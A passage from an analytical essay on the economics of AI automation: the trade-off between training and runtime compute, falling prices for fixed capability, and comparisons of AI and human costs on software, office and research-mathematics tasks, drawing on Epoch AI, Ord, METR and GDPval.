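A hundredfold rise in use justifies ten times more training and cuts the runtime compute per task tenfold. If running the AI cost $50 per hour of work in the smaller market, it would cost $5 in the larger one, so a firm that pays its clerks $25 an hour would automate only in the larger market. At m = 2, the same rise in use justifies only 4.6 times more training but cuts runtime compute per task by a factor of about 22.

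Competition between developers weakens this effect. If ten companies each train their own model and share the market equally, each expects a tenth of the use. At m = 1, each task then takes about 3.2 times as much runtime compute as it would with a single supplier.

Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that overtraining alone cuts runtime compute fivefold at most, so a tenfold cut would need another technique as well. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated a more modest saving for a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens for users. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data uses the least total compute, 28% less than the larger model, and reduces compute per token by 55%.

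Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models to see whether overtraining stops working. Their smallest model was still improving at 10,000 training tokens per parameter, 500 times the Chinchilla ratio, but the gains were smaller than formulas fitted to ordinary training runs predict. Other developers have also moved toward overtraining. Ruiloba Portilla finds that model size has been halving about every 15 months relative to the size the Chinchilla rule recommends.

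Repeated sampling strengthens the case for small models, because they can make more attempts on the same runtime budget. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, compared models with the same training compute and runtime budget. On simple reasoning problems, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters could make about 27 attempts, and at least one was right 58% of the time. A Chinchilla-style model with 901 million parameters could make about one attempt and was right 18% of the time. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the scores assume that someone can recognise the right answer without extra work.

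#### Increasing returns

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives the same rule for the split that minimizes total compute. In its example, a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running the model. If m = 1, using ten times more compute for training lets the developer use ten times less for running, so the total falls from 101 units to 20. The best amounts for training and running differ by more than a factor of ten only if m is below 0.1 or above 10, and the evidence does not support such values. Epoch AI therefore expects the two amounts to be roughly equal, unless developers exhaust the techniques that save runtime compute.

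In a separate analysis, Epoch AI uses the exchange to explain why AI has increasing returns to scale. Better training makes every copy of a model more productive. At a fixed quality, output is proportional to

R × T^m.

Doubling only the running compute doubles output. Doubling both running and training compute multiplies output by four when m = 1 and by eight when m = 2. Human labour has no equivalent effect, because training one person does not make millions of others more productive.

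This is a reason to expect the cost of automation to fall as AI spreads. However, the fourfold gain is in the amount of AI work, not its market value. Epoch AI does not account for the fall in price if AI supplied far more of the same service. It also expects the returns to end eventually, since every product takes some minimum amount of computation.

#### How developers divide their compute

Actual spending is fairly close to an equal split between developing models and running them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on other research compute and $1.8 billion on running models in 2024, and that it divided its compute roughly evenly between research and running models in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on running models in 2025.

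These figures are weak evidence for the rule. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most research compute goes into experiments, so T for the released models is much smaller than the research budget. If final runs took less than half of the $4 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, they cost under $2 billion, which is still similar to the $1.8 billion spent on running models. But experiments also improve later models, and companies often train for a market they expect to be much larger than today's.

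Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that until 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute when cloud partners sold access to its models, while Anthropic did. OpenAI's spending on running models therefore understates how much people used them. An equal split would also be close to optimal for a wide range of m, so it is weak evidence of the exact rate.

### Costs that return with every use

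Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, warns that improving AI by running models for longer creates costs that developers cannot spread over more users. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he values each order of magnitude of runtime compute at about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, the main phase of training, which is equivalent to m = 1.4. If developers reached a given capability by using 100 times more runtime compute, the same chips could run only 1% as many copies. The first human-level AI might then cost more than the people it could replace.

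This would shrink the surplus of digital workers that Davidson expects at the end of training. Ord is concerned that developers may no longer get much from larger pre-training runs, for example because they lack good data. The cheapest-split calculation doesn't address this problem, because it assumes the developer can always choose more training.

To see where recent gains came from, Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier Sonnet model that he assumed was its starting point. He separated the improvement at an equal number of tokens from the further improvement with longer reasoning:

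| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens, and the user pays for them every time. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI researchers attributed only about half of the gains to longer reasoning. Ord's division of the gains is clear but covers one pair of models. It also attributes all the gains from longer reasoning to runtime compute, although the extra training taught the model to use those tokens well.

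Epoch AI replies that the costs are real but temporary. Once an expensive model can produce good reasoning, developers can train a smaller one on its outputs, and the price of a given capability falls quickly. Training can also shorten the reasoning. *Think Right* (2025) describes a method that uses extra compute early in training but soon saves it back, because the model learns to write shorter chains of thought.

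Distillation allowed DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero to play at a professional level with little runtime compute, but superhuman play still required a lot. Its developers used tree search to find better moves than the network would choose alone, trained the network to predict those moves, and repeated the process. Without search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional. With search, the program reached 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players.

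Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that AI companies had not yet visibly made this repeated process work for language models. But office automation can get cheaper without it, because a developer needs only one round of distillation to turn an expensive model that can already check invoices into a cheaper one that does the same. Ord's objection is therefore more convincing for the newest capabilities than for tasks that AI has been able to do for a few years.

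Cost per task can also rise because AI is taking on bigger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that bigger tasks take people longer too. If a ten-hour job costs ten times as much as a one-hour job for both AI and a person, automation is equally attractive for both jobs. It becomes less attractive only if AI's cost rises relative to a person's for the same work. The essay illustrates this with invented data, so it clarifies what to measure but doesn't show which case applies.

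### Tasks that gain little from more runtime

Extra attempts help little if nobody can tell which answer is right. In the example with a 10% success rate, 20 attempts usually include a right answer, but choosing one at random still succeeds only 10% of the time. Programmers can run tests, and mathematicians can check formal proofs by computer. A manager choosing between 20 marketing plans may have to wait a year to see whether the chosen plan worked, and will never learn whether the others would have.

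*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. Extra sampling is a better use of compute than extra training when the scoring system is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage of sampling shrinks as the task gets harder. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks with objectively checkable answers and on work that takes people a long time and methodical thought.

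Missing information also limits how far runtime compute can replace training compute. An AI that checks invoices cannot work out by reasoning whether the buyer agreed to a discount over the phone. If it finds the answer by searching the company's emails, the new information has solved the problem rather than the longer reasoning.

Ruiloba Portilla cites research by Huang and colleagues in which models below a certain size could not learn rare and complex tasks, even with unlimited data, because common tasks used up their capacity. Small models made by overtraining or distillation may therefore cut the cost of routine work much more than the cost of unusual specialist work.

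Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to have solutions that are easy to check, and named hacking and chip design as possible examples. Software development now looks like a larger example, where tests exist. AI may be able to do such tasks long before it can do them cheaply. For most office work, extra runtime compute can replace less training compute, so developers will usually have to train a better model.

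## How fast the price of a given capability falls

If AI costs 100 times as much as a person for some task, people will keep doing it until that cost has fallen a hundredfold. That could take from about a year to more than a decade, depending on how quickly the price of a given capability falls.

Suppose AI costs c for the work a person does in an hour, the person costs w, and the cost of AI falls by a factor of g every year. After t years, AI costs c/gᵗ. It breaks even when this equals w, so gᵗ = c/w. Taking logarithms gives

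delay = log(c/w) / log g.

The table shows the delay in years for three starting ratios:

| Yearly fall in AI cost | AI costs 10 times the wage | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 times | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 1.4 times | 6.8 | 14 | 27 |

Going from a ratio of 100 to a ratio of 10,000 only doubles the delay, so even a large error in the starting cost has a limited effect on the estimate. The estimate is much more sensitive to how fast the price falls. GATE's largest runtime penalty, a factor of 100,000, would disappear in about seven years if the price fell by a factor of 5 each year, but would take 34 years at a factor of 1.4.

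The formula assumes that the task and the required standard stay fixed. This is reasonable for checking invoices but less reasonable for defending a computer network, because attackers also get better AI and last year's standard may no longer be good enough. A firm that always needs the newest model doesn't benefit much from the falling price of older capabilities.

It also assumes that the whole cost of AI falls. If checking and integration cost a constant h per hour, the cost of running the AI has to fall to w − h, and the delay becomes log(c/(w − h)) / log g. The insurer's employees cost $12 an hour. If the AI now costs $1,200 an hour to run and gets five times cheaper every year, integration costs of $5 an hour lengthen the delay only from 2.9 to 3.2 years, while costs of $11 lengthen it to 4.4 years. At $12 or more, the insurer never switches, however cheap the AI becomes to run.

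### The price of a token at fixed quality

AI companies usually charge business customers per token, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Epoch AI combined these prices with scores on six tests. For a score set by a record-setting model, it found the cheapest model at each later date that did at least as well. In March 2023, a million tokens from GPT-4, which scored 33% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, cost $37.50. By December 2024, the much smaller Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. A line fitted to six such prices falls by a factor of 40 a year. Across all the tests and score levels, the median price decline is a factor of 50 a year, with a range of 9 to 900.

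The analysis uses only 36 different prices, and some of the trends cover very short periods. One of the steepest is based on four models released within seven months in 2024, when the price of matching GPT-4o's GPQA score fell from $7.50 to $0.12. This 62-fold fall is equivalent to a rate of nearly 900 times a year on the fitted line. The median also depends on the period, rising from 50 to 200 times a year when Epoch AI removes the data from before 2024.

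The price data end in early 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which generate so many tokens that a price per token would be misleading. Epoch AI has since described the series as less than ideal evidence for this reason, and because the series is probably unusually prone to distortion by models that saw the test questions in training.

A newer and much larger dataset shows a far slower decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices and used 4,605 test scores to estimate each model's capability. The simplest price measure, a *matched-model index*, follows each model's price for as long as the model is on sale. This index fell by only 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but it misses most of the improvement because developers tend to introduce a better model at a price close to the old one's instead of cutting the old one's price.

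Zhu therefore also calculates a *hedonic index*, which estimates how price depends on capability and then tracks the price of a constant level of capability. The index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. At that rate, the price falls by a factor of 1.7 each year, and a hundredfold fall would take nine years.

Part of the difference from Epoch AI's 50 is that Zhu averages over all the models on sale, while a firm can choose the cheapest one that does the job. This can't explain all of it, because Zhu also tracks the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability, which fell by a factor of only 1.6 or 2.3 a year, depending on the level. The period may also matter, since Epoch AI's steepest falls came in 2024 and Zhu's main estimate starts in January 2025. Zhu's index did not fall at all between January and July 2026, and half of its total decline came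 in two months of 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. But Zhu's alternative estimates that go back to February 2024 show an even slower fall, of 21% to 23% a year, with intervals that include zero.

The size of the decline also depends on how Zhu measures capability. Six of the ten tests that link older models to newer ones show signs that some models had trained on the questions. Removing those six barely changes the ranking of the models, but it reduces the estimated yearly decline to between 29% and 32%, because a price index also depends on how much better one model is than another.

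Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports similarly fast declines, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. An economy model from 2026 can do more than one from 2023, so the price of a fixed capability should fall faster than the price of a tier.

The matched-model figure is a poor measure of progress, but it matters to firms. A firm that keeps using the same model sees its price fall by about 7% a year, and at that rate a hundredfold fall would take more than 60 years. To benefit from the faster decline, the firm has to keep replacing the model and checking that each replacement does the work properly. For a hospital that needs approval for every change, this could cost more than the cheaper tokens save.

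### The price of a completed task

Cheaper tokens make a task cheaper only if the number of tokens doesn't rise by as much:

cost per task = price per token × tokens per task.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured this product directly. They took the number of tokens that models used on three tests and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider charged, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost fell at a constant score. Their main results cover only models that were cheaper or better than everything before them:

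| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Price points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the fall in price as 5- to 10-fold a year. The software result is the closest to paid work but also the weakest, because its interval includes a rise in costs.

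The rate varied with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of achieving scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the cost for the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. This could mean that a capability gets cheaper very quickly when it is new and more slowly later, but the two rates describe different scores over the same months, so they don't establish that any one capability follows this path. If costs did fall 31-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold a year after that, a hundredfold fall would take 3.2 years, compared with 1.3 years at a constant 31-fold a year.

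Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This is compatible with a falling price for any given score. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, reaching the new record costs ten times as much as reaching the old one did. On GPQA Diamond, performance at constant cost improved about half as fast as performance overall.

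How a firm sets up its AI also changes the number of tokens a task uses. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compares agents that answer questions about data, using list prices from October 2026. Splitting the work among several agents raised the cost per task by a factor of 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models, with no change in token prices. The choice of model affected the cost much more. A basic run cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with the Chinese model GLM.

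Epoch AI more recently estimated that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. According to Zhu, Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach that level across models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

Zhu's data can't confirm or refute it. The first version of *The Price of Intelligence* reported a result for the price per completed task, but the current version withdraws it. Estimates of the yearly change in the logarithm of this price range from a rise of 0.79 to a fall of 0.58, depending on the method, and every interval includes zero. The main reason is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study.

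The main estimates imply very different delays for a task on which AI costs 100 times the wage:

| Source | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest token at a fixed score | 2021 to early 2025 | 50 times | 1.2 years |
| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a test at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
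| Zhu | Average token at fixed capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times | 9 years |

The second and third rows come closest to the decision a firm faces, because a firm pays for finished work and can look for the cheapest way to get it. They suggest a delay of two or three years, which is probably too short for most office work. Developers try to do well on well-known tests, so a cheap model that matches an expensive one on exam questions may still make more mistakes on a company's own invoices.

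### Two tests followed over time

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 achieved a record score in a high-compute setting that cost about $3,000 per task, according to Gundlach and colleagues. In 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per task. The cost per task had fallen by a factor of almost 6,000 in less than two years, or by a factor of at least 76 per year.

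That is much faster than the estimates of 5 to 13 times, partly because the starting price came from a demonstration. A company that wants to show that something is possible has little reason to save money, and some of the $3,000 may have bought only the last few points of the score. The first price of a new capability can therefore be a poor value for c in the delay formula.

Costs fell at a more ordinary rate on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December 2025. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, or roughly fivefold per year. A price index for tokens would have recorded an increase between these two models, even though solving the problems became cheaper.

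### Whether new capabilities stay expensive

Ord's concern about inference costs begins with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it try many solutions and rewarding the successful ones. He argues that this mainly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, which make each use of the model more expensive.

Ord's evidence includes two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more runtime compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Ord infers that reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match a 100-fold increase in runtime compute.

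Epoch AI replies that the charts have few points and no numbers on their compute axes, and that a later training method improved performance at more than twice the slope of an earlier one. The evidence for the figure of 10,000 is therefore weak. Even if Ord is right about reinforcement learning, he could be wrong about how long the costs last. His cost comparison uses models that were the best available when they came out, so it doesn't measure how much cheaper their abilities became afterwards.

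Epoch AI imagines an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the same work would cost $500 after two years. If it falls fivefold a year, the lower end of Epoch AI's range, the work would cost $2,000 after two years.

Ord's objection is mainly about the newest capabilities, so it matters whether these start out more expensive every year, relative to human pay. Suppose they do, by a factor of k. The delay then grows each year by

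log k / log g.

Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of record scores rises at rates that put k between 3 and 18. If g is between 5 and 10, each year's new capabilities then take 6 to 22 months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. Every task still becomes affordable eventually, but economic automation falls further behind technical capability each year. If k is 1, the delay stays the same from year to year.

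So the disagreement depends largely on k, and the evidence on k conflicts. The range of 3 to 18 comes from fixed sets of questions, which a person could answer for the same pay every year. Redwood Research compares successive frontier models on the longest tasks each can complete with a 50% success rate, and finds no increase in the ratio of AI cost to human cost. This comparison is the better guide to k because newly feasible jobs are often bigger, and so take people longer too.

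Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026 that he would not be surprised if AI kept completing longer and longer tasks, partly because of higher spending on inference. But he objected that the costs are exploding.

Epoch AI also gives reasons why its own rate might not last. Models below some minimum size probably can't work well as general agents, however developers train them. Heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle and tend to do unusually well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in cost may not carry over to real work. These problems matter most for long and varied tasks, which are also the ones where AI is likely to be expensive at first.

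### Falling costs and falling prices

The price of AI can fall because running it takes fewer resources or because the seller accepts a smaller profit, but a smaller profit can lower the price only so far. If a company charges $10 for something that costs it $4 to provide, competition can cut the price by a factor of 2.5 before the company loses money. That one-time cut equals about seven months of price decline when prices are falling fivefold a year.

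Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, help separate the effect of lower running costs from that of competition. Many providers can offer the same model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues find that, among these models alone, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on the mathematics test. Dividing the rates for all models by these rates leaves a factor of about 1.2 for competition on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on the mathematics test. Most of the fall in price therefore seems to come from lower running costs, although the intervals are wide enough that the true share could be quite different.

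Gundlach and colleagues then divide the open-weight rates by the improvement in hardware, which they put at about 1.4 times a year. What remains is a factor of about 3, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense that includes better training data and distillation. (The hardware factor may be slightly too high. The source they cite reports 30% more performance per dollar each year, which is a factor of 1.3, but they treat it as a 30% fall in cost.)

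If algorithms stopped improving, costs would fall only through hardware gains. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 chip delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, an improvement of about 1.5 times a year over roughly nine years. At annual improvements of 1.3 to 1.5 times, a hundredfold fall in cost takes 11 to 18 years. Automation could therefore be delayed by a decade or more even without integration costs.

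Recent price changes are hard to interpret as changes in cost. Fortune (2026) reports, using data from the payments company Ramp, that the average price US businesses paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Frontier models' share of usage also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% in September, so part of the price drop came from customers choosing cheaper models. A chip shortage could raise prices even if the computation a task needs stayed the same.

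Some price cuts apply only to certain uses or for a limited time. According to Forkast, Anthropic kept its basic token prices unchanged when it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, but cut the price of rereading stored text by 75%. Anthropic estimates that this saves about 25% on typical work and up to 45% for agents that repeatedly reread the same material. Google introduced Gemini 3.8 Flash at a price that doubles on 1 January 2027. For a firm whose costs otherwise fall fivefold a year, that increase would delay the break-even date by about five months.

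## What AI costs on real work, compared with a person

How soon falling prices make AI cheaper than a person depends on how their costs compare now. A firm needs to compare the cost of finished work, because AI sometimes fails and someone has to check its work. Comparing token prices with hourly wages is misleading because it leaves out the cost of failures and checking.

Suppose an AI attempt at a task costs k in compute and v in checking, and succeeds with probability q. (In this section, q is a probability, not a runtime requirement.) If the attempt fails, a person does the task at a cost of h. The expected cost is

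k + v + (1 − q) × h.

Without AI the firm pays h, so AI pays when

k + v < q × h.

Suppose the person costs $100, the compute $5 and the check $20, and the person does the task whenever AI fails. If AI succeeds half the time, the expected cost is $25 + $50 = $75. If it succeeds one time in five, the expected cost is $25 + $80 = $105, so it is cheaper to give the task to the person from the start. AI breaks even at a success rate of 25%. Free compute would lower that only to 20%, while free checking would lower it to 5%.

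The firm could also have AI repeat a task until it succeeds, which costs (k + v)/q on average, or $50 at a success rate of 50% and $125 at 20%. The break-even point is the same, but the calculation assumes that AI is equally likely to succeed on every attempt, even at a task it has just failed.

The rule understates AI's cost by leaving out failures that the checker misses. It also treats failed work as worthless, which overstates the cost because a person can often repair that work faster than they could redo it.

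### Software tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, compared the cost of AI and people on software tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 170 tasks that take people from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them and ran each AI system about eight times per task. They valued human time at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a level-4 Google engineer divided by 2,000 hours. More than 80% of the successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have.

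That figure excludes failed runs. If AI fails half the time and a failed run costs as much as a successful one, the compute cost per finished task doubles, but it is still only a fifth of the person's pay.

The choice of person to compare with AI matters more. In a separate test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. At the same hourly rate, an AI run that costs 10% of the contractor's pay for a task would cost 50% to 180% of the maintainer's. The gap should be smaller on the main tasks, which METR designed to need little background knowledge, but a firm's real work is often more like work on METR's own code. The Google salary used for comparison is also high, and at half that pay, every AI run would cost twice as large a share.

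The comparison leaves out the cost of checking AI's work because a program scored the main tasks automatically. On METR's own code, maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to judge an AI solution. One task took a maintainer five minutes, so with an average check, AI would have to succeed 70% of the time to break even, even if compute were free. It failed all 30 attempts. Another task took almost four hours, and the same check would take less than 2% of that time. Checking is a larger obstacle on short tasks, unless short tasks are also quicker to check.

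### The longest task worth giving to AI

METR summarises each model's ability by its *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter. The success rate a firm needs depends on how much it costs to make an attempt and check the result, so neither horizon generally marks the longest task that is economical to automate.

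METR's fitted curve for the success rate on a task of length t is

q = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β),

where T is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The gap between the two horizons implies a β of about 0.8 to 1. For a model with a two-hour horizon, this gives:

| Attempt and check, as a share of the person's cost | Success rate needed | Longest task worth trying |
|---|---|---|
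| 25% | 25% | 6 to 8 hours |
| 50% | 50% | 2 hours |
| 80% | 80% | 20 to 30 minutes |

A firm can profitably try AI on tasks the AI usually fails if compute and checking are cheap. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, the firm should use AI only on tasks much shorter than the AI's time horizon.

The limit in the first row depends on the shape of the curve relating success to task length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines the same METR results. With a half-life, the success rate would halve with every two hours added to the task, from 50% at two hours to 25% at four and about 6% at eight. The limit would then be four hours instead of six to eight.

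#### Agents' hourly cost

The share in the first column may rise with the length of the task. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord studied a chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that plots each model's time horizon against the money spent on running it. He divided the cost of attempting a task as long as the model's time horizon by the hours that task takes a person, which gives an hourly cost comparable to a wage. The human engineers in the chart cost about $120 an hour.

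Every model has a level of spending at which its hourly cost is lowest. Ord calls it the sweet spot, and it ranges from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Beyond it, extra spending adds less and less to the length of task a model can do. Grok 4's cost rises from $0.40 to $13 an hour by the time its performance levels off. OpenAI's models cost much more, and the cost-of-finished-work rule shows what that means for a buyer at a success rate of 50%:

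| Model and task | AI cost per hour of human work | One attempt | Person | Expected cost before checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 45 minutes | $13 | $10 | $90 | $55 |
| GPT-5, 2 hours | $120 | $240 | $240 | $360 |
| o3, 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 | $180 | $615 |

On the shorter task, a firm can spend up to $35 checking GPT-5's work and still pay no more than it would for the engineer. On the longer task, GPT-5 costs as much as the engineer and fails half the time, so a firm should not use it even if checking is free.

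The dollar amounts may be too high. Ord suspects METR had only estimated prices for OpenAI's models, and that the true costs could be several times lower. At a third of the price, GPT-5's expected cost on the two-hour task falls to $200, and AI becomes worth using if the check costs less than $40. His evidence that hourly costs rise with the time horizon also comes from only a few models, and he did not plot the costs against release dates.

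Redwood Research tested the trend more directly by capping the amount spent on AI for each task. Even with a cap of 1/32 of what a person would cost, or $3.75 an hour for an engineer paid $120 an hour, the time horizon doubled about every three months. The longer tasks that models completed did not cost more, relative to human pay, than the shorter ones.

Both results can be true, because Ord looks at models pushed close to their best performance, while Redwood Research looks at what they can do on a small budget. Redwood's analysis is more useful to a firm. An engineer with two hours of work to hand over can break it into pieces that AI does cheaply, or wait for a model that does the whole task on a small budget. But neither analysis includes the time people spend checking the AI's work, which limiting compute does not reduce.

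### Office work

Checking AI's work makes up most of the cost of using it in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs in 44 occupations. The tasks involve producing documents, spreadsheets, slides and other files. For 220 of them, other experts compared AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

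The average task took a professional 404 minutes, which costs $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing AI's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. The team calculated how many times cheaper AI was, first by counting only the model's fee, then by adding the review and the cost of having a person do the work whenever AI did not win the comparison:

| Model | Win rate | Model's fee alone | With review and rework |
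|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 times cheaper | 11% more expensive |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 times cheaper | 1.06 times cheaper |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 times cheaper | 1.13 times cheaper |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 times cheaper | 1.18 times cheaper |

GPT-5's fee is about 76 cents a task. Including an $86 review and a 61% chance that a person still has to do the work, the expected cost is $307, which is $54 less than having a person do the task from the start. The break-even win rate is 24%, and only GPT-4o is below it.

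Cheaper tokens would hardly affect these results, since a free GPT-5 would save only another 76 cents per task. Better models would help a lot. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current win rates are probably higher. But as long as someone spends $86 reviewing each task, even a perfect model can only cut the cost of the work to about a quarter.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that trying GPT-5 repeatedly until it produced a winning version would make the work 1.63 times cheaper, instead of 1.18 times. This estimate applies the average win rate to every attempt, so it is too high if there are some tasks the model can't do. They point out that it errs in the other direction by leaving out that a professional would improve the instructions after each failure and get faster at reviewing.

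#### What counts as success

In this calculation, AI succeeds only if an expert prefers its work to the professional's, which is a strict test. Other experts who reviewed the tasks GPT-5 lost most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If a firm accepts anything better than that, GPT-5 succeeds on at least 82% of tasks and the expected cost falls to about $151. The standard a firm requires therefore affects whether AI is worthwhile more than the difference between o3 and GPT-5 does.

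A firm that accepts weaker work must still avoid serious mistakes. Roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures, or just under 2% of all tasks, were catastrophic, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. If reviewers missed one in ten of these and each missed one cost the firm $30,000, the average loss would be $55 a task, slightly more than the $54 saving, which does not account for such losses.

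It also leaves out the review of the professional's work, which many firms would do anyway. If that review also costs $86, the saving from GPT-5 rises from $54 to about $88.

The tasks favour AI because each came with complete instructions and required no conversation with colleagues or customers. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the context. An hour of the professional's time costs about $54, so a firm that needs an extra hour to write complete instructions saves nothing. Office workers who deal with many small requests may spend longer explaining a task to AI than doing it themselves.

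*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how far AI can automate remote work. Whether AI is worth using at a given success rate depends on the size of the job and the cost of checking the result. Suppose AI succeeds on 5% of projects and each attempt costs $5. If a client can check the result within minutes, at a cost of $20, AI is worth trying on any project that would cost more than $500 by hand. If the check costs $100, the project has to cost more than $2,100.

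### Research mathematics on a fixed budget

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of them still unsolved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 that were open in August 2026 and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments, so checking was almost free.

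Four models solved no problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved two, in attempts that cost $218 and $247. The whole run of 68 attempts cost roughly $20,000, so including the failures raises the cost per solution to about $10,000, about 40 times the cost of a successful attempt. METR's comparison counts only successful runs, but leaving out failures matters much less there because its models succeed far more often.

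Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought the number of solved problems to five. The total cost was over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solution, but most of the successful attempts cost only a few hundred dollars, and the most expensive cost $1,384.

GPT-6 Astra's successes were concentrated in a few problems. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed to solve most of the others in a combined 172 attempts. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to the value of trying again. A buyer who tries each problem once or twice and then stops will pay much less per solution than one who keeps trying.

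These figures can't be compared with a human cost because nobody had solved the problems. At a salary of $120,000 a year, $10,000 pays for one month of a mathematician's time, which probably wouldn't be enough to solve most of them. AI is cheap by that standard, but only for a buyer who doesn't mind which problems it solves. Someone who needs a particular problem solved will usually spend the $300 without getting a solution.

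Requiring Lean probably raises the cost. An AI-generated proof of another Erdős result was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical writing, while a later Lean version had 1.2 million lines. Without the Lean requirement, AI would have less work to do, but experts would have to check its proofs by hand. The low success rate applies only to these models and budgets. According to Epoch AI (2026), 17 of the 68 problems now have solutions, including those found without AI.

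### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

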